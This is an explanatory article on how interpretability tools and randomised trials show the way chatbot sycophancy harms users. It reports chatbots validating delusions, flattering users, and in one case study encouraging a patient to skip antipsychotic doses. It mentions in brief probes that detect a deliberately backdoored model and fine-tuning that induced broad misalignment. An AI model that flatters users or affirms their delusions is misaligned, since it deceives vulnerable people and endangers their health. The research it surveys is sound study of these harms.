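# When Looking Inside a Model Helps Explain Chatbot Harms

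## The steps from training to harm and the evidence for each

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge collections of writing and produce text one small piece at a time. Some people have come to harm while using chatbots. Users, relatives and doctors have described delusions that grew over months of conversation, emotional dependence, and bad decisions that a chatbot encouraged. Researchers can study these harms through behavioural evidence, which is what a chatbot says and what happens to its users, or through internal evidence, which comes from the numbers inside the model that researchers can read, and sometimes change, while it is running. Most of what is known about harm to users comes from behavioural evidence, and how much internal evidence adds is an open question.

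### A conversation in five steps

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot one evening that the first letters of the television news headlines spell out instructions meant for him. The chatbot replies that the pattern is remarkable and that few people would have noticed it, then asks what the instructions are. He stays up decoding more headlines, and a few weeks later he has stopped going to work.

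| Step | In the invented conversation | How researchers observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and product design | Training rewarded agreeable replies; the app stores his earlier messages about the news | Comparing versions, settings or training data |
| The model's internal state | Numbers computed from his message tilt the reply towards agreement | Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering |
| The text | The chatbot confirms the code and praises him | Behavioural audits, transcripts |
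| The user's response | He grows more certain and keeps writing | Transcripts, trials |
| The outcome | He loses sleep and stops working | Trials, health records, personal reports |

The chain starts in training, before the man types anything. Developers train a model on text and then adjust it, often by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that this procedure rewards approval in brief, isolated exchanges, while people talk to the finished product over long periods. A reply that agrees with the user can win approval whether or not it does the user any good. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with, praises or sides with users more than the facts or their interests warrant. Sycophancy can reach a commercial product, as it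 did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI then withdrew.

Companies also design the product layer, which is everything around the model that shapes its use, including the system prompt (standing instructions that precede each conversation), memory of past chats, notifications, age checks and crisis messages. Two apps that run the same model can therefore treat the man with the code differently. For example, one might bring up last week's headlines unprompted.

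### Observing the text, the user and the outcome

The text is the easiest step to observe. In a behavioural audit, researchers have chosen or simulated users talk to a chatbot and score its replies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) contains scripts for simulated users. In one, the user has persecutory beliefs and wants them confirmed but must not say so openly. The test is whether the chatbot strengthens the beliefs or treats them as uncertain and recommends help.

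Auditors can also start from real conversations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions. They gave current models the conversation up to each of the user's messages and had another model judge the new replies. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion, in 15.6% of the scored replies, and GPT-4o did so in about 50%. The researchers selected these conversations because they had gone badly, so the rates do not show how often an ordinary user would get such a reply. The audit also cannot show how the person would have reacted to a better answer, because the user's next message always comes from the original transcript, whatever the new model has just written.

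Researchers study the user's response through chat transcripts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. It found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages and delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The logs show in detail how chatbot and user reinforce each other, but without a comparison group they can't show whether chatbots flattered these users more than they flatter people who come away unharmed.

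Outcomes are even harder to establish. Some of the evidence comes from personal accounts. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examined 185 reports from users and people close to them, and found delusions in 55.1% and a chatbot that validated the user's beliefs in 31.9%. Health records add a clinician's judgement. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a 2026 preprint, searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for mentions of AI among patients with psychosis. It found 73 such patients and classified 28 as having "AI psychosis", in most cases because a chatbot had reinforced ideas that were already distorted. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, so a mention of ChatGPT in a psychiatric file is not enough to show that ChatGPT caused harm.

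*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case similar to the invented one. A 19-year-old man believed that online media carried coded messages guiding him on a mission. He came to spend several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which repeatedly validated his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses of his antipsychotic. His psychiatrists thought this was a likely reason the drug was helping so little, though they thought there could be others, such as his poor insight into his illness. He was already reporting the coded messages when he was referred for treatment.

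A randomised trial addresses such rival explanations by assigning people by chance to versions of a chatbot that differ in one respect, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome between the groups to the version. Trials suit mild effects on healthy volunteers. No ethics committee would let researchers assign someone in the early stages of psychosis to a chatbot that confirms their belief in hidden codes, so for the gravest harms, the evidence for the last steps from training to harm comes from records and reports.

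### Activations, directions, probes and steering

Neither the user nor the auditor sees the second step. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. Each layer of the model updates the list, and the final version determines the next token. The numbers computed in the layers are called activations. A large model computes thousands of them per token at every layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

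Suppose a researcher records two activations while a model gives replies that agree with a false belief, and again while it gives replies that correct one. The activations average (3, 2) for the agreeing replies and (1, 1) for the correcting replies. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the vector v = (2, 1). This vector is a direction, which is a pattern in the activations associated with a concept or behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this subtraction as a popular way to find a direction.

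For the man's message about the news, the activations are h = (1, 2). To measure how far they point along v, the researcher multiplies the matching entries of h and v and adds the results, which gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. Scored the same way, the average agreeing reply gets 8 and the average correcting reply gets 3. With a cut-off halfway between, at 5.5, the researcher would predict a correction because 4 is below it. A rule like this is a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from activations. Usually a training procedure finds the weights and the cut-off from labelled examples.

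Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction while the model is running:

h' = h + λv

With λ = 1, the activations become (1, 2) + (2, 1) = (3, 3), which scores 9, well on the agreeing side. With λ = −1, they become (−1, 1), which scores −1. If the model then confirms the code in the first case and questions it in the second, the direction influences the reply. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) ran this check on two small open models with directions for sycophancy, "evil" and making up facts, and steering along each direction produced the matching trait. Kirk and colleagues tested steering with users, varying λ from −1 to +1 in a model that 2,028 people talked to over four weeks.

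Researchers have to name a property before they can train a probe for it, but they can train a sparse autoencoder without naming any. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations as a weighted sum of directions from a very large dictionary, with a penalty that keeps nearly all the weights at zero for any one token. Each entry in the dictionary is called a feature, or latent, and researchers work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it most. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Some of the features in the dictionaries were related to sycophancy. Up to 35% of the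 variation remained unexplained, and a behaviour may depend on something in that part.

All of these tools work best if models represent concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues call this a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list many counterexamples.

### Decoding a property and showing that the model uses it

An accurate probe can still be a poor guide to why a model behaves as it does. In the toy example, suppose most of the agreeing replies happened to be about the news and the second number tracks only the topic. A probe using only the second number would separate the two sets quite well, 2 against 1. It would also predict agreement for the man's message, whose second number is 2. But if the later layers use only the first number to produce agreement or correction, changing the second would not change the reply, even though the topic can be decoded from it.

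To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers can steer the model, or delete that information and see whether the behaviour changes, a method known as amnesic probing. A change is evidence that the model uses the information. If nothing changes, that is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information in more than one place.

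In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the features a probe reads can differ from those that affect a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to answer factual statements deceptively with True or False, and took a probe that reads truth from its activations. Then they ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder twice, once by how closely each lined up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements held back from the ranking, the contrast was much smaller, 12% against 8.5%, so the order of the results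 seems more reliable than their size. The experiment also tested only one-word answers about cities and chemical elements, which are very different from a late-night conversation about hidden codes.

In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's researchers both read and altered the internal activity of a model much closer to what the public uses. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on wrong answers in narrow subjects such as car maintenance, and it began to give unethical advice on unrelated matters. The activation of one sparse autoencoder latent rose markedly in the affected models. Adding that latent's direction to the original model produced the bad behaviour, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced it. At the steering strengths needed, some replies were incoherent or broke off, and OpenAI concedes that steering can feel like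 a "blunt instrument". A direction may also disturb several features at once, or work in one model and fail in another. Successful steering is good evidence that something along the direction influences the behaviour, but it does not explain the whole mechanism.

### Three jobs for internal evidence

Internal evidence might do three jobs in the study of chatbot harm, and they do not all need the same proof.

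One job is to identify the behaviour responsible for the harm. The reply to the man with the code contained agreement, praise, warmth and an invitation to go on. Each is a behavioural component, a separable part of the chatbot's conduct that might do harm by itself. Clinicians would single out the validation of delusions, meaning replies that affirm or elaborate a delusional belief. These components tend to appear together in text. If they have separate directions inside the model, as some kinds of sycophancy may, researchers could strengthen one without changing the others. This intervention, called steering, can show that the reply changes. Researchers would also need an outcome study, which measures what happens to users, to show that the change affects them.

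Another aim is to predict the harm of a new version before anyone has used it. Reading the model's internals may be enough for this, since a signal can predict harm without being part of its cause. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. Simple probes distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, without any account of the mechanism. Anthropic's researchers worked at an earlier step, using their directions to identify training data that would make a model more sycophantic. In both cases, though, the predictions were about the model's behaviour rather than harm to users. Such a reading could serve as a surrogate measure, a quantity measured early in place of the harm itself, but it would be useful only if changes in it predict changes in the harm.

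The third job is to guide regulation and redesign. A developer who wants the chatbot to stop confirming hidden codes needs to know the cause and find a remedy that doesn't make the product worse. Anthropic's researchers found that subtracting a trait's direction after training suppressed the trait but made the model less capable, whereas adding the direction during training kept the trait from forming, with little loss of capability. Regulators have a more basic difficulty because outsiders can seldom examine the activations of a commercial chatbot. Outsiders instead study an open-weight proxy, a model with public weights that stands in for the closed one, and their findings may not hold for the chatbot the man was using.

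## What internal evidence can add when users see only text

The man who decoded the headlines saw only the chatbot's sentences, not the model's activations. If those sentences harmed him, it is not obvious what the activations could add to an account of the harm. This is an argument for studying chatbot harm without looking inside the model, and it holds up well when the question is what a given conversation does to a given user.

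### The argument that the text is enough

The argument has two premises. One is that the model affects the user only through what the product displays. The other is that the researcher has the full conversation. If both are true, the model's internal state tells the researcher nothing more about the effect on that user. With Y for the user's outcome, R for the internal state and X for the text:

Y ⊥ R | X

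This reads "Y is independent of R given X", and statisticians say that X screens off R from Y.

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use a formal model of experiments in which people read text from a language model. A prompt produces an internal state, the state produces a text, and the language model can influence the reader's response only through that text. They point out that different internal states can produce the same text. For example, a language model might write a politician's biography and then repeat it word for word on request. The activations differ the second time, but a reader who sees only the biography can't react to the difference.

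The premise about display holds for current products if X is broadened to include everything the product shows the user or does on his behalf. Chatbots speak aloud and send notifications, and some send emails or make purchases for the user. These are all outputs, even though a voice can be warm when the words are not, and a payment affects the user even if nothing appears on the screen.

The premise about the full conversation fails more often. Suppose a researcher has only the chatbot's latest reply to the man. The model computed the activations behind that reply from everything he had written so far, so a probe might reveal weeks of talk about headlines that the reply does not mention. The app's memory raises the same problem. A stored note that he has stopped taking his medication would change the activations, and it would also be a warning about his health, even if the chatbot never mentioned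 it. In both cases the internal state helps to predict what happens to him because it carries information about him. It is still not an extra cause, because the same words would affect him the same way whatever internal state produced them. Imai and Nakamura avoid the problem by assigning prompts at random, so that a prompt carries no information about the person who reads the result, whereas in ordinary use the user writes the prompts.

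Any one version of a model computes its activations from the text it receives. If the researcher has all of that text, including the system prompt and the stored memory, the activations cannot contain anything about the user that the text does not.

A model's internal states can still help with analysing the text. A reply may combine several behaviours, and someone has to work out which of them affected the reader. Imai and Nakamura addressed a similar problem using data from an experiment in which 1,886 voters rated candidates' biographies from 0 to 100. Biographies that mentioned military service also differed in education, family and length. The researchers had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, reproduce the biographies, and used its internal states to adjust for these other differences. In simulations, their estimates had less error than those of methods that had to learn a representation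 of the text without the model's internal states. The method assumes that the feature of interest can vary while the others stay the same. This is plausible for military service but less so for the validation of delusions, because a chatbot can hardly affirm a delusion without also agreeing with the user.

Steering can create the variation. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, used sparse autoencoder features to generate texts that differed in a chosen property, such as one related to the civility of comments at council meetings. They warn that steering tends to change other properties too. In simulations with partly artificial data, simple estimates of the property's effect were badly biased, and the researchers needed a further statistical correction to reduce the bias.

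### Two versions with the same audit score

The argument about text takes the conversation as given, so it doesn't explain why the model produced that text or what it will produce in conversations nobody has tested. A hypothetical audit shows why this matters.

Auditors run 1,000 scripted chats in which the user states a false belief. In 100 of them, the user is distressed and writes emotionally. Those 100 chats are also long, because the auditors gave distressed users more to say. The other 900 are short and calm. Two versions of a chatbot, A and B, each validate the user's belief in 50 of the long, emotional chats and in none of the other 950, so both have a validation rate of 5%.

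Version A validates the belief because it reacts to emotional wording, while Version B does so because it becomes less reliable in long contexts. A validates the belief in half of all emotional chats, regardless of length, and B in half of all long chats, regardless of tone. The audit results cannot distinguish the two causes because every emotional chat was also long. If e is the share of chats that are emotional and l is the share that are long, A's rate is 0.5e and B's is 0.5l, so the rates differ whenever e and l differ.

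| Setting | Emotional chats | Long chats | Version A validates | Version B validates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Companion app | 40% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Tool for working with documents | 4% | 30% | 2% | 15% |

A researcher with access to the activations could look for the difference without writing any new chats. She would find a direction associated with emotional distress and subtract it while each version answers the same 100 long, emotional chats. If A's validations fell from 50 to 5 and B's stayed near 50, she would have good evidence that emotional wording leads A to validate. The result would be less conclusive for B, since the model might hold the same information somewhere else. Long context would be a likely cause of B's validations, but this test would not show that. Interpreting either result this way also requires that the direction represent distress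 and little else.

A wider behavioural test would be more direct. The auditors could write the kinds of chat they left out, say 20 short, emotional ones and 20 long, calm ones. Version A should validate the belief in about 10 of the short, emotional chats and none of the long, calm ones, and version B should do the reverse. Chance is very unlikely to mislead the auditors, because the probability that a version that validates half the time would never do so in 20 chats is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

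### Predicting unseen behaviour from familiar inputs

Researchers have deliberately created this situation with very small models. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 models to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. A model could get every training example right by checking either that the string had as many opening as closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order. Most models followed one rule or the other, and a few judged these strings by their first symbol, a shortcut they did not rely on for strings like those in training.

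The researchers could often predict which rule a model would follow on new strings using only its attention patterns on familiar ones. Attention patterns are the weights a model gives to different symbols as it processes a string. Models in which some of these patterns tracked nesting errors usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. But when the researchers disabled the components that produced these patterns, they found that some had made the models less likely to follow the nesting rule. Although the patterns helped predict behavior, they would be a poor basis for a repair, since a developer who removed those components to get rid of the nesting rule might strengthen it.

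These models had at most three layers and dealt only with brackets, so the result is a proof of concept. Li and colleagues confirmed their predictions with a behavioural test on 1,000 new strings, and that test alone would have revealed each model's rule.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for larger models and tests it on five tasks. The method identifies the internal features that cause correct answers on familiar inputs, then checks whether the model uses the same features on an unfamiliar input to predict whether its answer will be correct. This might flag a doubtful reply during a conversation, but because the method needs the unfamiliar input, it could not by itself forecast how many such replies a companion app will produce next month. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) presents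 an optimistic view of forecasting from model internals in general, but states that detecting failures on unfamiliar inputs "remains a significant challenge".

### When an internal finding adds something

The two versions suggest that internal evidence adds to an explanation when it distinguishes between causes that fit the available behavioural data equally well, and the distinction changes a prediction or a fix.

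Bayes' rule makes the first half precise. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that emotional wording causes a version's validations and H₂ the hypothesis that long context does. D is the behavioural data and I the internal finding:

P(H₁ | D, I) / P(H₂ | D, I) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)] × [P(I | D, H₁) / P(I | D, H₂)]

The audit result is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the middle ratio is 1 and the audit does not change the odds. If the odds start even and the steering result is eight times as probable under H₁, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of emotional wording.

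The second half of the criterion concerns how people would act on those odds. For a companion app, the forecast is 20% if emotional wording is the cause and 5% if long context is the cause. The repairs differ too. Version A probably needs more training on how to answer distressed users, while Version B might improve if the app repeated its instructions late in a long chat.

Many internal findings would fail this test. A latent for sycophancy may be active whenever a chatbot flatters its users, but that does not favour one cause of the flattery over another. Locating the flattery in one layer rather than another separates two possibilities, but adds little if the forecast and the repair stay the same. The word "available" also matters, because an internal finding loses most of its value once somebody has run the extra chats.

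In this example, the extra chats take little work. For each version, the auditors need 40 new conversations and someone to score them. The internal test requires access to the model's weights, labelled examples to find the direction, 100 steered replies to score, and a check that the direction represents distress. That check would probably involve more behavioural tests.

The comparison changes when many properties might be causing the harm. Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no properties takes 2^10 = 1,024 kinds of chat, or 20,480 chats at 20 of each kind. Varying one property at a time takes only 220 chats, including a baseline, but misses properties that do harm only in combination. A search of the model's internals could shorten the list first, much as Feldman and colleagues rank features to decide which properties of a text to vary. It could also find a property that no auditor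 had thought of, which is perhaps the best reason to run one.

### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Philosophers of medicine have long disagreed about whether establishing a causal claim requires evidence of a mechanism as well as a correlation. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that it normally does. On this view, a trial in which a chatbot's users came to harm might not establish that the chatbot caused the harm without some evidence of how it did so.

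Their critics think this asks too much. Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, calls the discovery of mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method". He cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who had strong evidence in the nineteenth century that disinfecting doctors' hands prevented deaths from childbed fever. Many doctors resisted because he had no plausible mechanism, and the one he proposed was wrong. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, adds that people took aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

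Advice on how babies should sleep was once based on a mistaken mechanism, and studies revealed the danger without identifying the correct one. From 1943 to 1988, books recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts, based on what Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, call "untested theory". Howick counts this advice among harmful practices based on wrongly identified mechanisms. When pooled, the studies available by 1970 show that the odds of sudden infant death were about three times as high for babies on their fronts as for babies on their backs. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a systematic review at that time might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK alone.

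The advice on babies' sleeping position changed because of studies that compared babies who had died with similar babies who had not. Researchers didn't have to explain the deaths first, and by definition these deaths remained unexplained after a full investigation. According to the Lullaby Trust's *Sleeping Position* (2026), the UK rate of these deaths fell from 2 per 1,000 live births in 1989 to 0.5 per 1,000 in the decade after the "Back to Sleep" campaign. A fall over time is weak evidence on its own, but rates dropped 50–70% in many countries after similar campaigns.

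Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, replies that the thesis requires evidence only that some mechanism exists, and that enough good trials can supply it by ruling out other explanations. He treats precaution separately, since it can be right to act before anyone has established the cause if acting has few downsides or waiting is dangerous. Howick had already objected that if a trial counts as evidence of a mechanism merely because every effect must have one, the requirement adds nothing. His objection seems right for a large, well-run trial. The thesis is more convincing when evidence is limited, and Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, defend it partly by arguing that studies of mechanisms and studies of outcomes tend to have different biases, so each can make up for the other's weaknesses.

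Mechanisms matter most when researchers apply a finding to a new population. Williamson gives the example of the chemical d-limonene, which causes cancer in male rats through a process that depends on a protein specific to them. The International Agency for Research on Cancer therefore did not conclude that d-limonene causes cancer in people. A developer who moves version A from a document tool to a companion app makes the same kind of inference. She needs to know that emotional wording sets off the validation, but not necessarily which activations are involved.

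## Randomised experiments that isolate a chatbot behaviour

Randomised trials can show whether a chatbot's behaviour affects users, and researchers don't need to examine the model's activations to run them. Most of the causal evidence on sycophancy comes from such trials. The main difficulty is building two versions of a chatbot that differ in only one behaviour.

### What random assignment does

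Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about an argument with her sister. Let Y(1) be how sure she would be that she was right after talking to a sycophantic version, and Y(0) how sure she would be after talking to another version. The effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, because she has the conversation only once, but researchers can estimate its average over many people. When chance decides who gets which version, the groups are alike on average in everything that came before the chat, such as how lonely people were or who had started the argument. So, with E for an average over people:

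E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y | sycophantic version] − E[Y | other version]

A randomised experiment measures the combined effect of everything that differs between the chatbot versions, so researchers have to control what differs. They define the treatment, usually as an instruction in the system prompt, and keep the model, the interface and the task the same for everyone. Then they check whether the versions really behaved differently (a manipulation check) and compare outcomes they chose in advance.

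### Sycophancy after an argument

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants. They first audited 11 models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

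In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the sycophantic version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other version was instructed to treat them as the opposite. The manipulation check confirmed that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

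After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did. They were also half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where ratings of being in the right were 62% and 43% higher and willingness to apologise or make amends was 28% and 21% lower. In letters to the other person in the conflict, half of the participants in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others. Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

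These outcomes are intentions and judgements that people reported soon after a single exchange. Nobody later checked whether the participants made up with the other person.

### The choice of comparison

Cheng and colleagues compared the approving chatbot with a version instructed to disapprove. The difference between the groups could therefore arise because approval made people stubborn, because criticism made them contrite, or both. They acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that participants often read "neutral" replies as approval.

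Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did build a neutral version. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people used either that version or a sycophantic one to consider conflicts. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. This suggests that part of the earlier effect came from the criticism, but it is not a failed replication, because blame is a different outcome from willingness to apologise.

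A trial can also compare a chatbot with no chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of choices, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Participants then decided with no chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's leaning, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's leaning. Its users converged less, but they ended no further apart than people who had not chatted. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the ordinary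 chatbot to push people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think users took useful information from the chatbot and discounted its flattery. If so, a sycophantic chatbot can be worse than a franker one and still better than no chatbot. A developer choosing between two versions needs to know which is better, while a parent deciding whether a teenager should use a chatbot at all needs to know whether using one is better than not. Investment choices also differ greatly from a quarrel or a delusion, where the user may have no reason to discount what the chatbot tells them.

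### Trials that last for weeks

Emotional dependence presumably takes more than one conversation to develop. In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. Because GPT-4o tends to agree with users, the researchers used a second call to a language model to remove approving language from the neutral version's replies. They checked the versions with benchmarks, an automated judge that scored a sample of the conversations, and questions to the participants.

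People who talked to the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who talked to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). Their inclination to take a personal problem to the chatbot also moved 0.37 points closer to their inclination to take it to friends and family. They did not spend measurably less time with other people.

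The result on satisfaction is suggestive at best, because it came from an exploratory measure. The trial found no clear effect on three of its four primary outcomes, which were feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and an inflated view of oneself. The researchers also wrote the conversation topics around doubtful choices, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that uncritical approval could do harm. Sycophancy probably has fewer chances to do harm in everyday use.

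The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial that tested text and voice versions of ChatGPT rather than its agreeableness (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day through text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because there was no comparison group without a chatbot.

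In the trial's most striking result, people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. However, participants chose how long to chat instead of being randomly assigned a duration, so the trial does not show that longer use caused these differences, and lonely people may simply have chatted more.

At equal daily use, people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. This comparison has a subtler weakness, because the voices themselves changed daily use, which averaged 4.35 minutes with text and 6.16 minutes with the engaging voice. If lonely people chatted for ten minutes with any version, and the engaging voice led contented people to chat for ten minutes too, the voice group's ten-minute users would include more contented people than the text group's. They would then look less lonely even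 if the voice had no effect on loneliness. Comparing the groups as assigned, without adjusting for use, would avoid this problem.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity affected their relationships. Replika was also no more habit-forming than the word games. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot group had kept using Replika, while 62% of the word-game group had kept playing.

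A trial with groups of 78 and 77 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, but only about a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.20, the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found for satisfaction. The null result is therefore good evidence against a large average effect but weak evidence against a small one. Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw more human qualities in Replika reported larger, mostly positive effects on their social lives. They propose that seeing the chatbot as human is the mechanism, but they did not assign anyone to see it that way. Because the treatment was the whole app, even a clear effect would not have shown which of the chatbot's behaviours caused it.

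### Prompts that change several behaviours at once

Trials of sycophancy test a narrower treatment, but it often changes more than sycophancy. A prompt that asks for more agreement may also make replies warmer, longer or less accurate, and the trial then measures the combined effect of these changes.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured one such side effect. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts and had a simulated user repeatedly challenge its answers to factual questions. Accuracy was 59.6% with no special prompt, 81.9% with a prompt to put accuracy first, and 8.7% with a prompt to be strongly sycophantic. A person who talks to the strongly sycophantic version may get both more agreement and more false statements, and either could harm them.

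*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which people rated chatbots designed to be more or less sycophantic. The more sycophantic chatbots scored 2.17 standard deviations higher on uncritical agreement, 1.85 higher on obsequiousness and 0.46 higher on excitement. People tended to trust a chatbot less when they found it more obsequious, but more when they found it more excited. Overall sycophancy had little relation to trust, probably because these opposite associations largely cancelled out. For the same reason, a trial that changed all these traits together could find no effect on trust.

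Standardising the tone does not fully isolate a behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their versions the same instructions on tone and format, but the sycophantic version still gave more self-focused advice. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues ran, the sycophantic version raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. Fang and colleagues found that their versions differed in content as well as sound. They classed 47% of text replies as empathetic, compared with 29% of replies in the neutral voice.

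Whether this is a flaw depends on the research question. If researchers want to know what happens when people use a chatbot that approves of everything they do, one-sided advice may be part of the treatment. But a developer who wants to keep the encouragement and add the other person's side needs to know the separate effects of encouragement and one-sided advice.

### Separating the components

A factorial design tests every combination of the components, so each one appears with and without the others. Here are invented results for the simplest case, where the two components are agreement and praise, and the outcome is how certain users were that they were right, on a scale from 0 to 10.

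| | No praise | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot takes no side | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Chatbot agrees | 5.0 | 5.2 |

If researchers compared only a version with both behaviours and a version with neither, they would find a difference of 1.2 and attribute it to sycophancy. The full table shows that agreement accounts for 1.0 of it and praise for 0.2. If the figure for agreement with praise were 7.0 instead, agreement would add 1.0 without praise and 2.8 with it. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a two-version trial cannot detect it.

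In one of their experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues varied approval and style independently, making some replies warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Warmth is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of approval, at least for people reading a single reply.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adopted the user's opinion or kept a balanced view, and that either paid compliments or kept a neutral tone. Adopting the user's opinion increased trust when the tone was neutral but reduced it when the chatbot also paid compliments, apparently because the combination seemed insincere. Blatant flattery may therefore be less persuasive than agreement without compliments.

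Other experiments separate the evidence a chatbot offers from its tone. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. If a participant guessed that the numbers went up by two, one version of the chatbot offered a set that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and another offered one that broke it, such as 2, 8, 14. Examples chosen to fit a guess can never count against it, so a perfectly rational person who mistakes them for independent evidence will become more confident without getting closer to the truth.

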